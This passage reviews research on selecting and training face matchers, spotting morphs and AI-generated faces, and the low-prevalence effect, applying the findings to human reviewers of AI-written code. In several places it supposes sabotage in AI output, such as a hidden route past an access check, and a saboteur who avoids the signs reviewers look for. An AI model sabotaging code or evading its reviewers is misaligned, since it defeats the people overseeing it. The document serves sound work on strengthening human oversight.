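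If a talent for faces carries over only partly to other images of people, there's no reason to expect a face test to find good reviewers of code or research. The safer lesson is that a test should use a sample of the work itself, which can predict performance better than a general test of the underlying skill. In Balsdon and colleagues' study, the Glasgow test and a standard face-memory test had correlations of 0.46 and 0.41 with performance on the passport task a week later. An earlier attempt at the passport task, with different faces, had a correlation of 0.60. A test for people who will check AI-written code could use realistic code changes, some with planted faults.

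### Working out the gain

Personnel psychologists use a short formula to estimate how much a selection test will improve performance:

gain = validity × selection intensity × spread

Validity is the correlation between test scores and job performance. Selection intensity is how far above average the chosen people scored on the test, in standard deviations. It rises as the organisation selects a smaller share of candidates. If scores follow a bell curve, the top half average 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, and the top tenth average 1.755. Spread is the standard deviation of job performance, or roughly how much people differ in how well they do the job.

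The formula works because a test score is only a partial guide. If the test predicted the job perfectly, people who scored 1.755 standard deviations above average would also be 1.755 standard deviations above average at work. With a validity of 0.43, we should expect them to be only 0.43 × 1.755, or about 0.75, standard deviations above average. If one standard deviation of job performance is 10 percentage points of accuracy, the gain is:

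0.43 × 1.755 × 10 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

A validity of 0.43 is realistic for face matching, since it lies between the two correlations that Balsdon and colleagues found for standard tests. If unselected staff got 75% of decisions right, the top tenth on the test would get about 82.5% right. Choosing them would cut errors by almost a third, which is well worth the effort of giving a test, but they would still get about 17.5% of decisions wrong.

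The table gives the gain in percentage points for other cases, again with a spread of 10 points:

| People chosen | Validity 0.20 | Validity 0.43 | Validity 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Top tenth | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Top 2% | 4.8 | 10.4 | 14.5 |

A police force with thousands of staff can choose only the top 2%. A company that has 20 engineers and needs ten of them to review AI-written code is in the first row, and unless its test is very good, it will gain only a few points. The first column is realistic too, since *Super-recognizers* (Ramon, Bobak and White, 2019) cites a correlation of only 0.18 between standard face tests and spotting a person in a crowd. *Upright and inverted unfamiliar face-matching tasks* questions whether matching tests measure everyday face recognition at all, partly because small changes in the angle of a photo can sharply reduce people's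 scores.

Ramon and colleagues reached similar estimates by simulating groups of 1,000 candidates with an average accuracy of 75% and varying how well the recruitment test predicted the real task. At a correlation of 0.5, which they considered the best case for existing tests, choosing everyone more than one standard deviation above the mean improved accuracy by about 8 points, and choosing only those more than two above improved it by about 12. The formula gives almost the same answers with a spread of 10 points. But they note that the stricter rule would leave a passport office with only two or three successful candidates out of 100.

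Balsdon and colleagues measured the gain directly by selecting students who had averaged at least one standard deviation above the mean on three face tests in the first session, including the passport task itself. A week later, these students got 77.9% of the passport task right, compared with 70.5% for the whole group. This 7.4-point gain is close to the one in the worked example, though the study used a different cut-off and mix of tests. Many of the selected students scored below the whole group's average, so a team chosen this way can be expected to gain, but each member can't be guaranteed to do better.

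Selection improved the overall score mostly by reducing false alarms. The chosen students wrongly picked out a face 13.1% of the time, compared with 20.8% for everyone. They caught only slightly more fraud, finding the applicant's face, the sign of fraud in this task, 78.1% of the time, compared with 74.5% for everyone. An organisation that chose reviewers this way to catch sabotage might see its accuracy figures improve but catch little more sabotage.

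### Why high scorers look better than they are

If an organisation chooses reviewers with a test, their scores on that test will exaggerate how much it has gained. A test score depends partly on ability and partly on luck, such as a few correct guesses or a good night's sleep. The top scorers are more likely than others to have had good luck, which won't carry over to the next test, so their scores will tend to fall. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

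The New South Wales selection shows the size of the effect. All 38 officers had averaged more than 1.7 standard deviations above the norm in the screening tests. In the laboratory, they averaged 1.68 standard deviations above the students on matching and 1.23 on memory, both below the 1.7 that every officer had exceeded in screening. Twelve of the 38 (32%) scored below 1.7 on both skills.

In the worked example, suppose that scores on the selection test also have a spread of 10 points. The top tenth will then score about 17.5 points above average. If the correlation between two attempts at the test is 0.6, as it was for the passport task, their lead will shrink to about 10.5 points when they take it again, because about 7 points were luck. It will shrink again to 7.5 points in the job, because the test and the job require slightly different skills. Estimating the gain from the scores used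 to choose people would therefore make it look more than twice as large as it is.

A second test for everyone who passes the first gives a more accurate figure and removes some of the people who passed by luck. Harder tests would also help. Balsdon and colleagues noticed that so many students scored near the top of the Glasgow and memory tests that the tests couldn't separate the very good from the exceptional. Requiring a high score on each of several tests, rather than a high average, also protects against luck. All 11 New South Wales officers who had met the strict rule still scored well above the students' average in the laboratory.

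## What does training change?

The usual training courses for face matchers improve accuracy little or not at all. Yet most organisations that employ face matchers rely on courses to make them accurate, and many treat attendance as evidence of competence. Some much shorter lessons do improve accuracy, seemingly because of what they teach.

"Training" can mean at least three things. One is general advice on how to approach the task, such as comparing two faces part by part. Another is instruction in diagnostic signs, the particular details that separate flawed items from sound ones. A third is practice with feedback, in which people learn after each decision whether they were right. Most courses mix all three, so only a few experiments can show which one helps.

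### What professional courses contain

*Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* (Towler, Kemp and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the teaching materials of eleven courses. Police forces, passport offices, border agencies and similar bodies in Australia, Finland, the UK and the US provide nine of them, and a private biometrics company provides the other two. Most last one day. All eleven teach facial anatomy, encourage trainees to compare faces part by part, and include exercises with feedback. Many also teach trainees to classify features, for example by labelling a face shape as round, square or diamond.

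These courses draw little on research. Fewer than half mention that matching strangers' faces is difficult, only two refer to studies of error rates, and only one cites any experiment to support what it teaches. An international working group publishes guidelines for such courses, but they cite no evidence that the recommended methods work. Towler and colleagues knew of only one earlier published evaluation, from the 1970s, in which police officers who took a three-day course did no better afterwards than an untrained group.

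### Four courses, before and after

The researchers then tested people before and after four of the courses, using different but equally difficult pairs of faces each time. Control groups took the same tests, but with a course in between that wasn't expected to help, such as one on workplace safety. Without a control group, an improvement might only mean that people do better the second time they take a test. In all, 236 trainees from government agencies and the police took part, along with 152 novices, of whom 60 took a face-matching course and 92 were controls.

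| Course | People trained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two online courses, one hour each | 60 students | No gain on any of three tests |
| Half a day, face to face | 204 government staff | No gain on any of three tests |
| Three days, face to face | 32 police officers and civilian staff | Small gains on two tests, none on realistic casework |

The results for the online courses were between 33 and 111 times more likely if the courses had no effect than if they worked. Students might not have paid much attention to an online course, but the half-day course doesn't have this problem. An experienced instructor taught it to people who had compared faces at work for an average of seven years, and they didn't improve either. About half of them had taken a similar course before and might already have learned what it taught, but the 99 who hadn't also showed no gain.

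The control group for the half-day course was 42 people recruited online. A stricter comparison would have used staff from the same agency, randomly assigned to take the course later.

The three-day course introduces police staff to the slow, feature-by-feature method that facial examiners use. Trainees improved on a shortened Glasgow test, reaching 93%, while a control group of 20 students did not improve. The trainees also improved on a test that mixed upright and upside-down faces, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. But on the test closest to their work, which paired a good photo such as a mugshot with a poor one such as a CCTV image, the trainees scored 72% after the course, compared with 71% for the control group.

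Towler and colleagues suggest that poor images may not contain enough detail for comparing features carefully to help. That could well be true, but the trainees were learning to deal with such images. Examiners' ratings of how similar two ears or two noses look are also a better guide to identity than novices' ratings, and examiners lose less accuracy than novices when faces are upside down. The course did not make trainees more like examiners in either respect.

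The study couldn't measure the effect of mentoring by senior colleagues, so longer training may still explain part of the examiners' advantage.

### Teaching people where to look

A lesson of about six minutes did better than the half-day course. Towler, Keshwa and colleagues, in *Diagnostic Feature Training Improves Face Matching Accuracy* (2021), based the lesson on what examiners know. This approach had already worked for telling the sex of day-old chicks. In 1987 the psychologists Biederman and Shiffrar studied an expert who had sexed 55 million chicks and found that one small bead, convex in males and concave in females, showed a chick's sex. After they explained this to novices in about a minute, the novices' accuracy rose by nearly 40%, and they did as well as five professionals with at least 18 years of experience.

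To find the equivalent for faces, the researchers used data from an earlier study. Examiners and novices had rated the similarity of 11 features in pairs of faces from 1 to 5, then decided whether each pair showed the same person. The researchers calculated how well each feature's ratings predicted the right answer. This method doesn't depend on people being able to explain how they do the task.

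For the examiners, the most informative features were the ears and facial marks, such as moles, freckles and scars. The least informative were the mouth and the shape of the face. Novices reported relying mainly on the eyes and face shape, even though face shape was one of the least useful features.

The lesson had four steps:

1. Trainees learned to stop looking at the face as a whole, and especially at the triangle formed by the eyes and mouth, and to compare one feature at a time.
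2. They learned that ears and facial marks are the most useful features and saw a graph that ranked several features.
3. They studied the parts of the ear, such as the lobe, and the ways in which ears and marks differ between people.
4. They looked at example pairs with these features highlighted. Similar features were evidence for the same person, and differences were evidence for two people.

A second group received the same kind of lesson about the wrong features. Its graph had reversed labels, which made the mouth and face shape appear most useful. A third group studied conflict resolution.

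In the first experiment, with 60 students, those who learned about ears and marks improved from 83% to 88% (area under the curve), and the other two groups didn't reliably change. The photos came from the same collection that the researchers had used to identify the best features, so the lesson might have worked only for that collection. A second experiment therefore tested 121 people online with different photos. On the Glasgow test, the correct lesson raised accuracy from 81% to 86%, while the lesson about the wrong features lowered it from 81% to 74%.

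This second group provides the best evidence on general advice. Its members learned to compare faces feature by feature, as the professional courses recommend, and either did not improve or got worse. Towler and colleagues suspect that the courses fail because they don't tell trainees which features to concentrate on.

Trained people got better at spotting mismatches, where the photos showed two different people, but not at recognising that two photos showed the same person. Their sensitivity improved but their criterion didn't shift, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. (Hahn and colleagues write that this lesson raised the rate of false positives. If they mean accepting two different people as one, the original results suggest the opposite.) When one photo in each pair was of low quality, trained people still did better on mismatches, but their overall accuracy didn't reliably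 improve.

The researchers estimate that the lesson gives trainees about half of the examiners' advantage over novices. In the earlier study, examiners scored 89% and novices 78%, a gap of 11 points, and the lesson added about five. This estimate is rough because it compares different people on different tests. The trainees also took the second test right after the lesson, and nobody checked whether they still looked at ears a month later.

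### The features that specialists choose

If training teaches people to copy experts, it matters whether the experts look in the right places. Hahn and colleagues provide some evidence on this from an experiment in which specialists uncovered a hidden face one feature at a time.

Specialists who could choose what to uncover strongly preferred the ears. When they got the right answer from a single feature, it was the ears about three-quarters of the time. Decisions based only on the ears were right 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing between the two people.

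Their other preferences were less reliable. The specialists rarely chose the forehead, although decisions based only on it were right 94% of the time. That figure comes from few decisions, and the true accuracy could be as low as 71%. They chose the nose more often, although it was less useful. Across all nine features, there was no reliable relationship between how often specialists uncovered a feature first and how often it led them to the right answer (a correlation of 0.24). Moles and scars weren't among the options, so the experiment couldn't test the other half of the six-minute lesson.

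Ordinary people seem to be even worse at finding useful features themselves. Hahn and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which participants did better when directed to the right features, but couldn't pick them out on their own afterwards.

For AI-written code, this suggests that asking senior reviewers what they look for is not enough. Researchers could collect code changes with known faults and ask skilled reviewers to rate how suspicious each part of a change looks, including the access checks, error handling and tests. They could then calculate which ratings predict a real fault and build a lesson around those parts. A lesson based on a plausible but wrong list of parts to check might do harm, as the one about mouths and face shapes did.

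### Why trainees' opinions are a poor guide

Before the second round of tests, 93% of the staff who took the ineffective half-day course believed that it had improved their accuracy. In the control group, who had spent an hour learning about conflict resolution, 31% also thought they had become better at matching faces.

The online experiment with the six-minute lesson produced a very similar pattern. Ninety-one percent of the people who learned about ears and marks believed they had improved, and on average they had. But 86% of those who learned about the wrong features also believed they had improved, although that group became less accurate. Among the controls, 31% again believed they had improved.

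People probably judge a lesson by whether it made sense and gave them something to do. Both versions did that, and trainees could not have learned from comparing mouths that ears are a better guide. An organisation that evaluates a course with a satisfaction survey will therefore learn very little about whether it works. It may also end up with reviewers who are more confident but no more accurate. Towler and colleagues consider this a particular risk when a course never mentions how difficult the task is.

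### Tips and practice for spotting morphs

Passport staff can also learn to recognise morphs, the digital blends of two people's photos. In *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017) asked people to compare a passport-style photo with a genuine photo. People who didn't know about morphing accepted 68% of the even blends as a match. In a second experiment, people given brief guidance accepted 21%, but they were still more likely to accept an even blend than a photo of a similar-looking person.

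The 2018 experiment by Robertson and colleagues tested how much practice adds to such guidance. After their first, uninformed attempt, all 80 participants received two tips: look for the ghostly outline of another face, and look for the outline of someone else's hair across the forehead. Half of them then practised with 20 pairs, each containing a morph and a genuine photo. After every choice they learned which was the morph and had three more seconds to study it. The other half spent the time searching for numbers among letters.

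| | Tips only: before | Tips only: after | Tips and practice: before | Tips and practice: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphs found | 50% | 71% | 45% | 79% |
| Genuine photos wrongly picked | 23% | 7% | 27% | 7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.70 | 2.29 | 0.45 | 2.62 |

Both groups found more morphs and raised fewer false alarms. Sensitivity rose by about 2.2 in the group that practised and by 1.6 in the group that didn't, a difference that was probably not due to chance. But the practice group started slightly lower, so it finished only a little ahead. Most of the improvement came without feedback. Every participant received the tips, so some of the improvement may have come from doing the task a second time rather than from the tips.

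Only people who had done badly at the start gained extra from practice. Among the better half of each group, sensitivity rose by 1.5 with or without practice. Robertson and colleagues cite an earlier study of ordinary face matching in which feedback also helped the weakest people most.

Feedback alone doesn't reliably help, however. Towler and colleagues call the evidence for it in face matching mixed, and the one-hour and half-day courses didn't work even though they included exercises with feedback. Practice with feedback may help mainly when there is a clear sign to look for, such as a ghostly hairline. An organisation could reasonably use it to bring its weakest reviewers closer to the rest, but would need items with known answers, because ordinary work provides little feedback when flaws are rare.

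### A five-minute lesson on AI-generated faces

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested whether training can help people who are already exceptionally good at recognising faces. Their two experiments involved 664 volunteers, including 283 super-recognisers. They used artificial faces from StyleGAN3, an image generator whose faces many people find more convincing than photos of real people.

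The lesson took about five minutes. Trainees saw six artificial faces with the faults pointed out, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth or an odd-looking hairline. They judged ten practice faces, with feedback after each, and then saw the examples again. Other volunteers took the test without a lesson.

In the first experiment, people saw one face at a time and judged whether it was real. Untrained super-recognisers caught 41% of the artificial faces and trained ones caught 64%. Other people caught 31% without training and 51% with it. Training helped both groups by a similar amount, so it didn't close the gap between them.

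The training was less effective than the hit rates suggest. Untrained volunteers of ordinary ability had a d′ of −0.49, which means they called real faces artificial more often than they did artificial ones. With training, d′ was −0.07, which is no different from guessing. The trained volunteers caught half of the artificial faces because they called about half of all faces artificial. Trained super-recognisers did better than guessing, but their d′ of 0.74 was less than half of what ordinary people achieve on the Glasgow test.

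In the second experiment, people saw a real and an artificial face side by side and tried to pick the artificial one. Training was associated with smaller differences here. Super-recognisers were right 64% of the time with training and 54% without it, while the others were right 48% of the time with training and 42% without it.

Gray and colleagues didn't give the untrained groups a substitute lesson, and the trained groups took nearly twice as long over each face in the first experiment. Part of the gain may therefore have come from looking more carefully. According to *AI is getting better and better at generating faces* in Live Science, Meike Ramon, who reviewed the paper and also worked on the Berlin Police study, noted that nobody retested the trainees later. She also pointed out that the study can't show how much any one person improved, because different people took the test with and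 without the lesson.

A more detailed lesson helped people spot synthetic faces but also led them to mistake more real photos for fakes. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) taught 95 people to examine a face region by region and look for a long list of faults, including unnaturally smooth skin, mismatched earrings and lopsided features. A control group of 89 people had a coffee break instead. The trained group's hit rate on synthetic faces rose from 57% to 79%, but their accuracy on real photos fell from 78% to 63%. The control group hardly changed on either measure.

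These averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.9 before the lesson and 1.1 after it. The trainees had become slightly better at telling fake faces from real ones and much more willing to call a face fake. Their overall accuracy rose by less than four points and was not reliably higher than the control group's. An organisation that counted only the fakes caught would have overestimated how much the lesson helped.

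Training doesn't always make people more suspicious. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), 32 intelligence analysts took a 30-minute lesson on AI-generated images. Their accuracy rose by 9 percentage points, mainly because they got better at recognising real images as real.

### Will the lessons last?

A lesson can lose its value because people forget it or because the fakes change. Some evidence on forgetting is encouraging. *Enhancing Human Detection of Real and AI-Generated Hyperrealistic Faces* describes four experiments with 661 people on DISCERN-AI, a lesson that combines instruction with practice. People consistently did worse than chance without the lesson and better than chance after it. A shortened version still helped 20 days later.

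Much of the lesson corrects false impressions. The University of Southampton explains in *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) that people tend to assume a well-proportioned, familiar-looking face is real, although these qualities suggest it is artificial. Memorable faces are more likely to be real. Trainees also learned to ignore smooth skin and smiles, which don't help to tell real faces from artificial ones. They caught more artificial faces and raised fewer false alarms. Rehman and colleagues had taught people to treat smooth skin as a warning sign, which may be one reason their trainees rejected so many real photos, though the two studies used slightly different kinds of image.

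Changes in the fakes are a more serious problem, as research on morphs shows. In *Face morphing attacks*, Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019) repeated the earlier attempt to train people, but with morphs as good as those criminals would be likely to use. Over four experiments, training produced no improvement. Gray and colleagues explain that the earlier morphs still had blurred hair and jawlines, which trainees could learn to spot. Kramer's team removed these faults and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin.

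The same is happening with AI-generated faces. Scientific American's *How to spot an AI-generated face, according to science* points out that visual glitches can disappear after a software update or when someone rewords a request. A fraudster can also generate many faces and discard any with an obvious fault. Rehman and colleagues expect their guidelines to need updating for future generators, and note that developers could use the guidelines to make fakes more realistic.

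Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, tried to avoid this problem by training people on six overall qualities rather than individual glitches. People learned to judge how distinctive, memorable, expressive, attractive, symmetrical and well-proportioned a face is. AI-generated faces look average because generators learn patterns shared by very large numbers of faces, and the six qualities reflect that averageness. A Canadian team repeated the training with new participants. According to the University of Victoria's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, accuracy rose by nearly 30% in less than an hour, and people also became faster.

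Signs that come from how generators work should stay useful longer than flaws such as a misplaced tooth. But so far Dawel and colleagues have shown a benefit only for faces from the StyleGAN family, and they don't yet know whether it carries over to other generators. The DISCERN-AI experiments also used a single StyleGAN model.

Training people to check AI-written code would run into the same difficulty, because each new model may make different mistakes, and a saboteur who knew which signs reviewers look for could avoid them. The signs that last longest are probably those the sabotage can't work without. In the file-access example, a saboteur could easily tidy up a strange comment or an unusual variable name, but the code must still contain a route that lets the unauthorised account in. A reviewer who has learned to trace every route to "access allowed" can look for that one however well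 the code is written.

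## What happens when flaws are rare?

People tend to miss a larger share of flaws when flaws are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. The effect is large and reliable when people search images for a hidden object, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In face matching the results are mixed, and the effect seems to depend partly on how people learn that mismatches are rare. Most of the figures on selection and training come from tests in which half the pairs were mismatches, so they may be too optimistic for a reviewer who sees one flawed item in a hundred.

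### Searching for rare targets

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search simulated images of baggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same pattern in searches for road hazards, tumours in mammograms and a letter T among Ls. It also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

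Targets can be much rarer than 1%. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), analysed a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. Of the game's 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Each tenfold drop in how often an item appeared lowered its detection rate by about the same number of percentage points.

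Mitroff points out that cancer may be present in up to 1% of mammograms, but any particular sign of cancer is about ten times rarer. Something similar is probably true of flaws in AI work. A reviewer might see ordinary bugs every day but almost never see a hidden way around an access check.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which about half the images contained a target with one in which 30% or fewer did (usually 2% to 5%). When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (their criterion was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average), but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The shift in criterion did not reliably differ between professionals and novices.

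The true shift may be smaller than 1.8. Small studies tended to report the largest shifts, which often happens when striking results are easier to publish. Caruso and colleagues also left out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the publications didn't report enough data.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. It is hard to say how much rarity contributes to misses in real screening, because some tumours and weapons would be hard to see however often they appeared.

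### Rare impostors

In 2014, Papesh, who later tested the notaries, ran an early experiment with Goldinger on how the rarity of mismatches affects face matching. Volunteers compared more than 200 recent photographs with student ID photos taken up to seven years earlier. Mismatches made up half the pairs for some people and 10% for others (Medical Xpress, 2014). The first group missed about 20% of the mismatches and the second about 45% (Davis, Dray and colleagues, 2021, *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching*). Telling people about their errors, urging them to take their time and letting them reconsider all had little effect.

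*You shall not pass* (Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues, 2020) followed this up with three experiments. In the first, 91 students judged 140 pairs of faces from the Glasgow collection, of which 20%, 50% or 80% were mismatches. The students made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rarer. Their criterion (how readily they called a pair a mismatch) shifted, but their d′ (how well they could tell matches from mismatches) did not reliably change.

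The other two experiments used photos taken at least six months or a year apart, which made it harder to tell an impostor from someone whose appearance had changed. The 168 students saw mismatches in 10%, 50% or 90% of the pairs. Some got feedback after every decision, some only after mistakes and some never. With either kind of feedback, accuracy again fell on the rarer kind of pair. Without feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on accuracy, although the criterion still shifted in the last experiment. These estimates are rough because each combination of rarity and feedback had only about nine students, and those in the 10% group saw just ten mismatches.

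People who check IDs for a living do no better than the public. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested security guards, police officers, border officers and bar staff alongside the public, with 704 people in one experiment and 1,462 in another. Participants compared a video of a person turning their head with a passport photo. The researchers thought bar staff might be an exception because they see more fake IDs, but every group missed a larger share of impostors when impostors were rare. Among the 403 professionals who checked IDs in their current job, neither years of experience nor days of training predicted how many impostors they accepted.

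### Studies that found no effect

Some face-matching studies have not found that people miss more mismatches when mismatches are rare. Weatherford and colleagues describe a 2010 series of experiments by Bindemann, Avetisyan and Blackwell, in which everyone judged 50 pairs and the last one was a mismatch. One group had already seen 24 mismatches and the other had seen none, but the second group didn't miss the last pair more often. Weatherford and colleagues object that the final mismatch was a much closer likeness than the earlier ones, so the first group had got used to obvious impostors. That objection weakens the result but doesn't make it evidence for the effect. Stephens and colleagues didn't find the effect either. Neither their study nor the 2010 one gave people feedback after each pair.

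Davis and colleagues even found the reverse. In their first experiment, they didn't say how common mismatches were and gave no feedback until the end. The 452 people of ordinary ability were better at spotting mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatches than when half were. The mismatch rate made no difference to the 317 super-recognisers.

In a second experiment, Davis and colleagues told 841 people with above-average scores roughly how common matches and mismatches would be. Those who knew that most pairs were matches caught 85% of the mismatches, compared with 86% for those who knew that the two kinds were about equally common. When matches were rare, people recognised only 70% of them, down from 80%. So a warning about rarity shifted people's decisions, but it barely affected how often they missed mismatches, which is the error that matters most at a border.

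### When feedback makes misses worse

The main difference between these studies seems to be feedback. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted about one standard deviation more in visual-search experiments that gave feedback after every decision than in those that gave none. They also cite a 2018 study by Papesh, Heisick and Warner that found the effect in face matching only when people received feedback.

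Weatherford says in the Psychonomic Society's *Is that you?* that feedback "only made you better at whatever was more prevalent". A plausible reason is that when 90 face pairs in 100 are matches, most of the feedback confirms that "same" was the right answer, so people learn that mismatches are rare and start to need more evidence before calling a pair a mismatch.

People can miss more flaws when flaws are rare even if they get no feedback. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students classified white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students knew the exact share of cancerous cells in each block and got no feedback during the main task. They still missed a larger share of cancerous cells as these became rarer, and at 10% prevalence they missed 51.1% of them. But the thesis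 *An analysis of face matching accuracy and related variables* found a smaller effect among people who knew how rare mismatches were. Nobody has yet explained why the same information helps in some tasks and does harm in others.

Laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate the problem for reviewers of AI work, who seldom learn straight away whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues make this point about screening jobs in general. But the feedback reviewers do get is likely to be as lopsided as a passport officer's, because developers will complain when a reviewer flags sound code. A reviewer could easily conclude that false alarms are the mistake to avoid.

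Without feedback, people sometimes err in the opposite direction. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people began to count borderline cases as members of a category when it became rare. A reviewer who rarely finds a serious flaw might similarly start to flag trivial ones. However, this effect has appeared mostly in simple sorting tasks, and not reliably in searches.

### Why accuracy favours a strict reviewer

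When flaws are rare, a reviewer makes the fewest errors by adopting a stricter criterion, so a stricter criterion isn't necessarily a sign of carelessness. This follows from the two bell curves that define d′.

Put the zero point halfway between the curves, so that sound items give an average impression of −d′/2 and flawed items an average of +d′/2. At an impression of strength x, the curve for flawed items is e^(d′x) times as high as the curve for sound ones. In other words, a flawed item is that many times more likely than a sound item to look this suspicious. But sound items are also more common. If a share p of all items is flawed, there are (1 − p)/p sound items for every flawed one. An item that looks this suspicious is therefore more likely to be flawed than sound only if

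e^(d′x) > (1 − p)/p

Taking logarithms gives the criterion that maximises accuracy:

c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

When half the items are flawed, c is 0, exactly between the two curves. As flaws get rarer, c rises. The hit rate is the part of the flawed curve that lies above c, and the false-alarm rate is the part of the sound curve above it. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, the results are:

| Share of items flawed | Best criterion for accuracy | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
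|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 20% | 0.69 | 62% | 4.5% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row. At 1% prevalence, the reviewer is most accurate overall when they let nine in ten flaws through.

Suppose 10,000 items include 100 flawed ones. The reviewer can either maximise accuracy or keep the neutral criterion of 0:

| | Maximises accuracy | Stays neutral |
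|---|---|---|
| Flaws caught, out of 100 | about 10 | about 84 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 | about 5 | about 1,570 |
| Total errors | about 95 | about 1,590 |
| Flagged items that are really flawed | 2 in 3 | 1 in 20 |

Someone who approved all 10,000 items without reading them would make 100 errors, barely more than the reviewer who maximises accuracy. An organisation that judges reviewers by their percentage of correct decisions therefore rewards them for flagging almost nothing.

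The neutral reviewer makes sense only if misses are much worse than false alarms. If a miss costs k times as much as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes

c = ln((1 − p)/(p × k)) / d′

This equals 0 when k is (1 − p)/p, which is 99 at 1% prevalence. So staying neutral is best if one missed flaw does as much harm as 99 false alarms. If someone needs ten minutes to look into each false alarm, the missed flaw would have to do as much harm as losing about sixteen and a half hours of work. A security hole could easily do more harm than that, but a misspelt heading wouldn't. If a missed flaw does only 10 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion would catch about 44 of the 100 flaws and raise about 160 false alarms.

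Each additional flaw caught also brings more false alarms than the one before. Moving from the strict criterion to the neutral one adds about 21 false alarms per extra flaw caught on average, but 99 for each of the last few.

People seem to shift their criterion in the direction the formula predicts, but not as far. Papesh and Goldinger's volunteers missed about 20% of mismatches at 50% prevalence and 45% at 10% prevalence. If their criterion was neutral at 50%, their d′ was about 1.7, and maximising accuracy at 10% would have meant missing about 68%.

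### Strict, inattentive or too quick

A reviewer can also miss rare flaws because their attention fades or because they stop looking too soon. These problems need different solutions, so it helps to tell them apart.

When the criterion shifts, the reviewer notices something odd but decides it isn't odd enough to flag. Hits and false alarms both fall, and d′ stays the same. Fading attention also lowers both rates, but it lowers the measured d′ too. Suppose the neutral reviewer's mind wanders on 30% of items and they approve those without taking them in. Their hit rate drops from 84% to about 59% and their false-alarm rate from 16% to about 11%, so the d′ calculated from those rates falls from 2 to about 1.4. The reviewer is still as able as before when paying attention. Telling them that misses are serious won't help with items they never took in.

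Someone who stops checking an item too soon never reaches the part with the flaw. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* explains that when targets are rare in baggage searches, people look at fewer objects and answer "nothing there" faster. Wolfe and Van Wert's model of visual search therefore includes two thresholds, one for calling an object a target and another for giving up.

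Researchers still disagree about how much each process contributes. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, d′ stayed stable, which suggests that a shift in the criterion causes the misses. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation for moving images. But the 2026 study *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* argues that searchers disengage more often when targets are rare and that most misses happen during those lapses.

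In face matching, the evidence mostly favours a shifted criterion. Giving Papesh and Goldinger's volunteers a second look had little effect, and someone who looks again with the same criterion will usually reach the same answer. The volunteers did answer faster when they missed a mismatch, which could mean they had stopped looking too soon, but then a second look should have helped. A shifted criterion may not be the whole explanation, because d′ also fell when mismatches were rare in several of Weatherford and colleagues' experiments, although it rose in Davis and colleagues' experiments.

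Stopping too soon is probably a bigger problem for reviewers of AI work than for face matchers, because there is much more to overlook in a 60-page report or a change to several hundred lines of code than in two photographs. An organisation could check for this by recording which files reviewers open and how long they spend on each. If reviewers miss flaws in files they never opened, they need smaller batches or a list of places to check. If they opened the file containing the flaw and approved it anyway, the problem may be their criterion, or they may have been unable to see the flaw.

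### What helps, and what it costs

Most attempts to remove the low-prevalence effect have failed. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, including slowing people down, having two people search together and adding other, more common targets. The only one that worked was giving searchers short bursts in which targets were common and they received feedback, then returning them to long stretches with few targets and no feedback. They found more of the rare targets afterwards but also raised more false alarms. Weatherford and colleagues note that bursts of mismatches have not removed the effect in face matching.

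Rewards can help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when different targets earned different rewards than when all earned the same. The formula predicts this, since a miss forfeits more when the reward for a catch is larger. But when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

Misleading feedback also works. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers told searchers they had missed targets when there were none. The searchers became more willing to report a target and found more of the real ones. In a simulated mammography task, exaggerated reports of misses made people too ready to see cancer. Few organisations would want to lie to their reviewers, and the method would presumably stop working once the reviewers found out.

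An honest alternative is to mix in seeded items, which have known answers, and tell reviewers that some of their work will contain them. Airports already do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener the threat was false. Seeded items make flaws seem more common than they are. Because their answers are known, they also show how many flaws a reviewer misses, which can't be measured from ordinary work.

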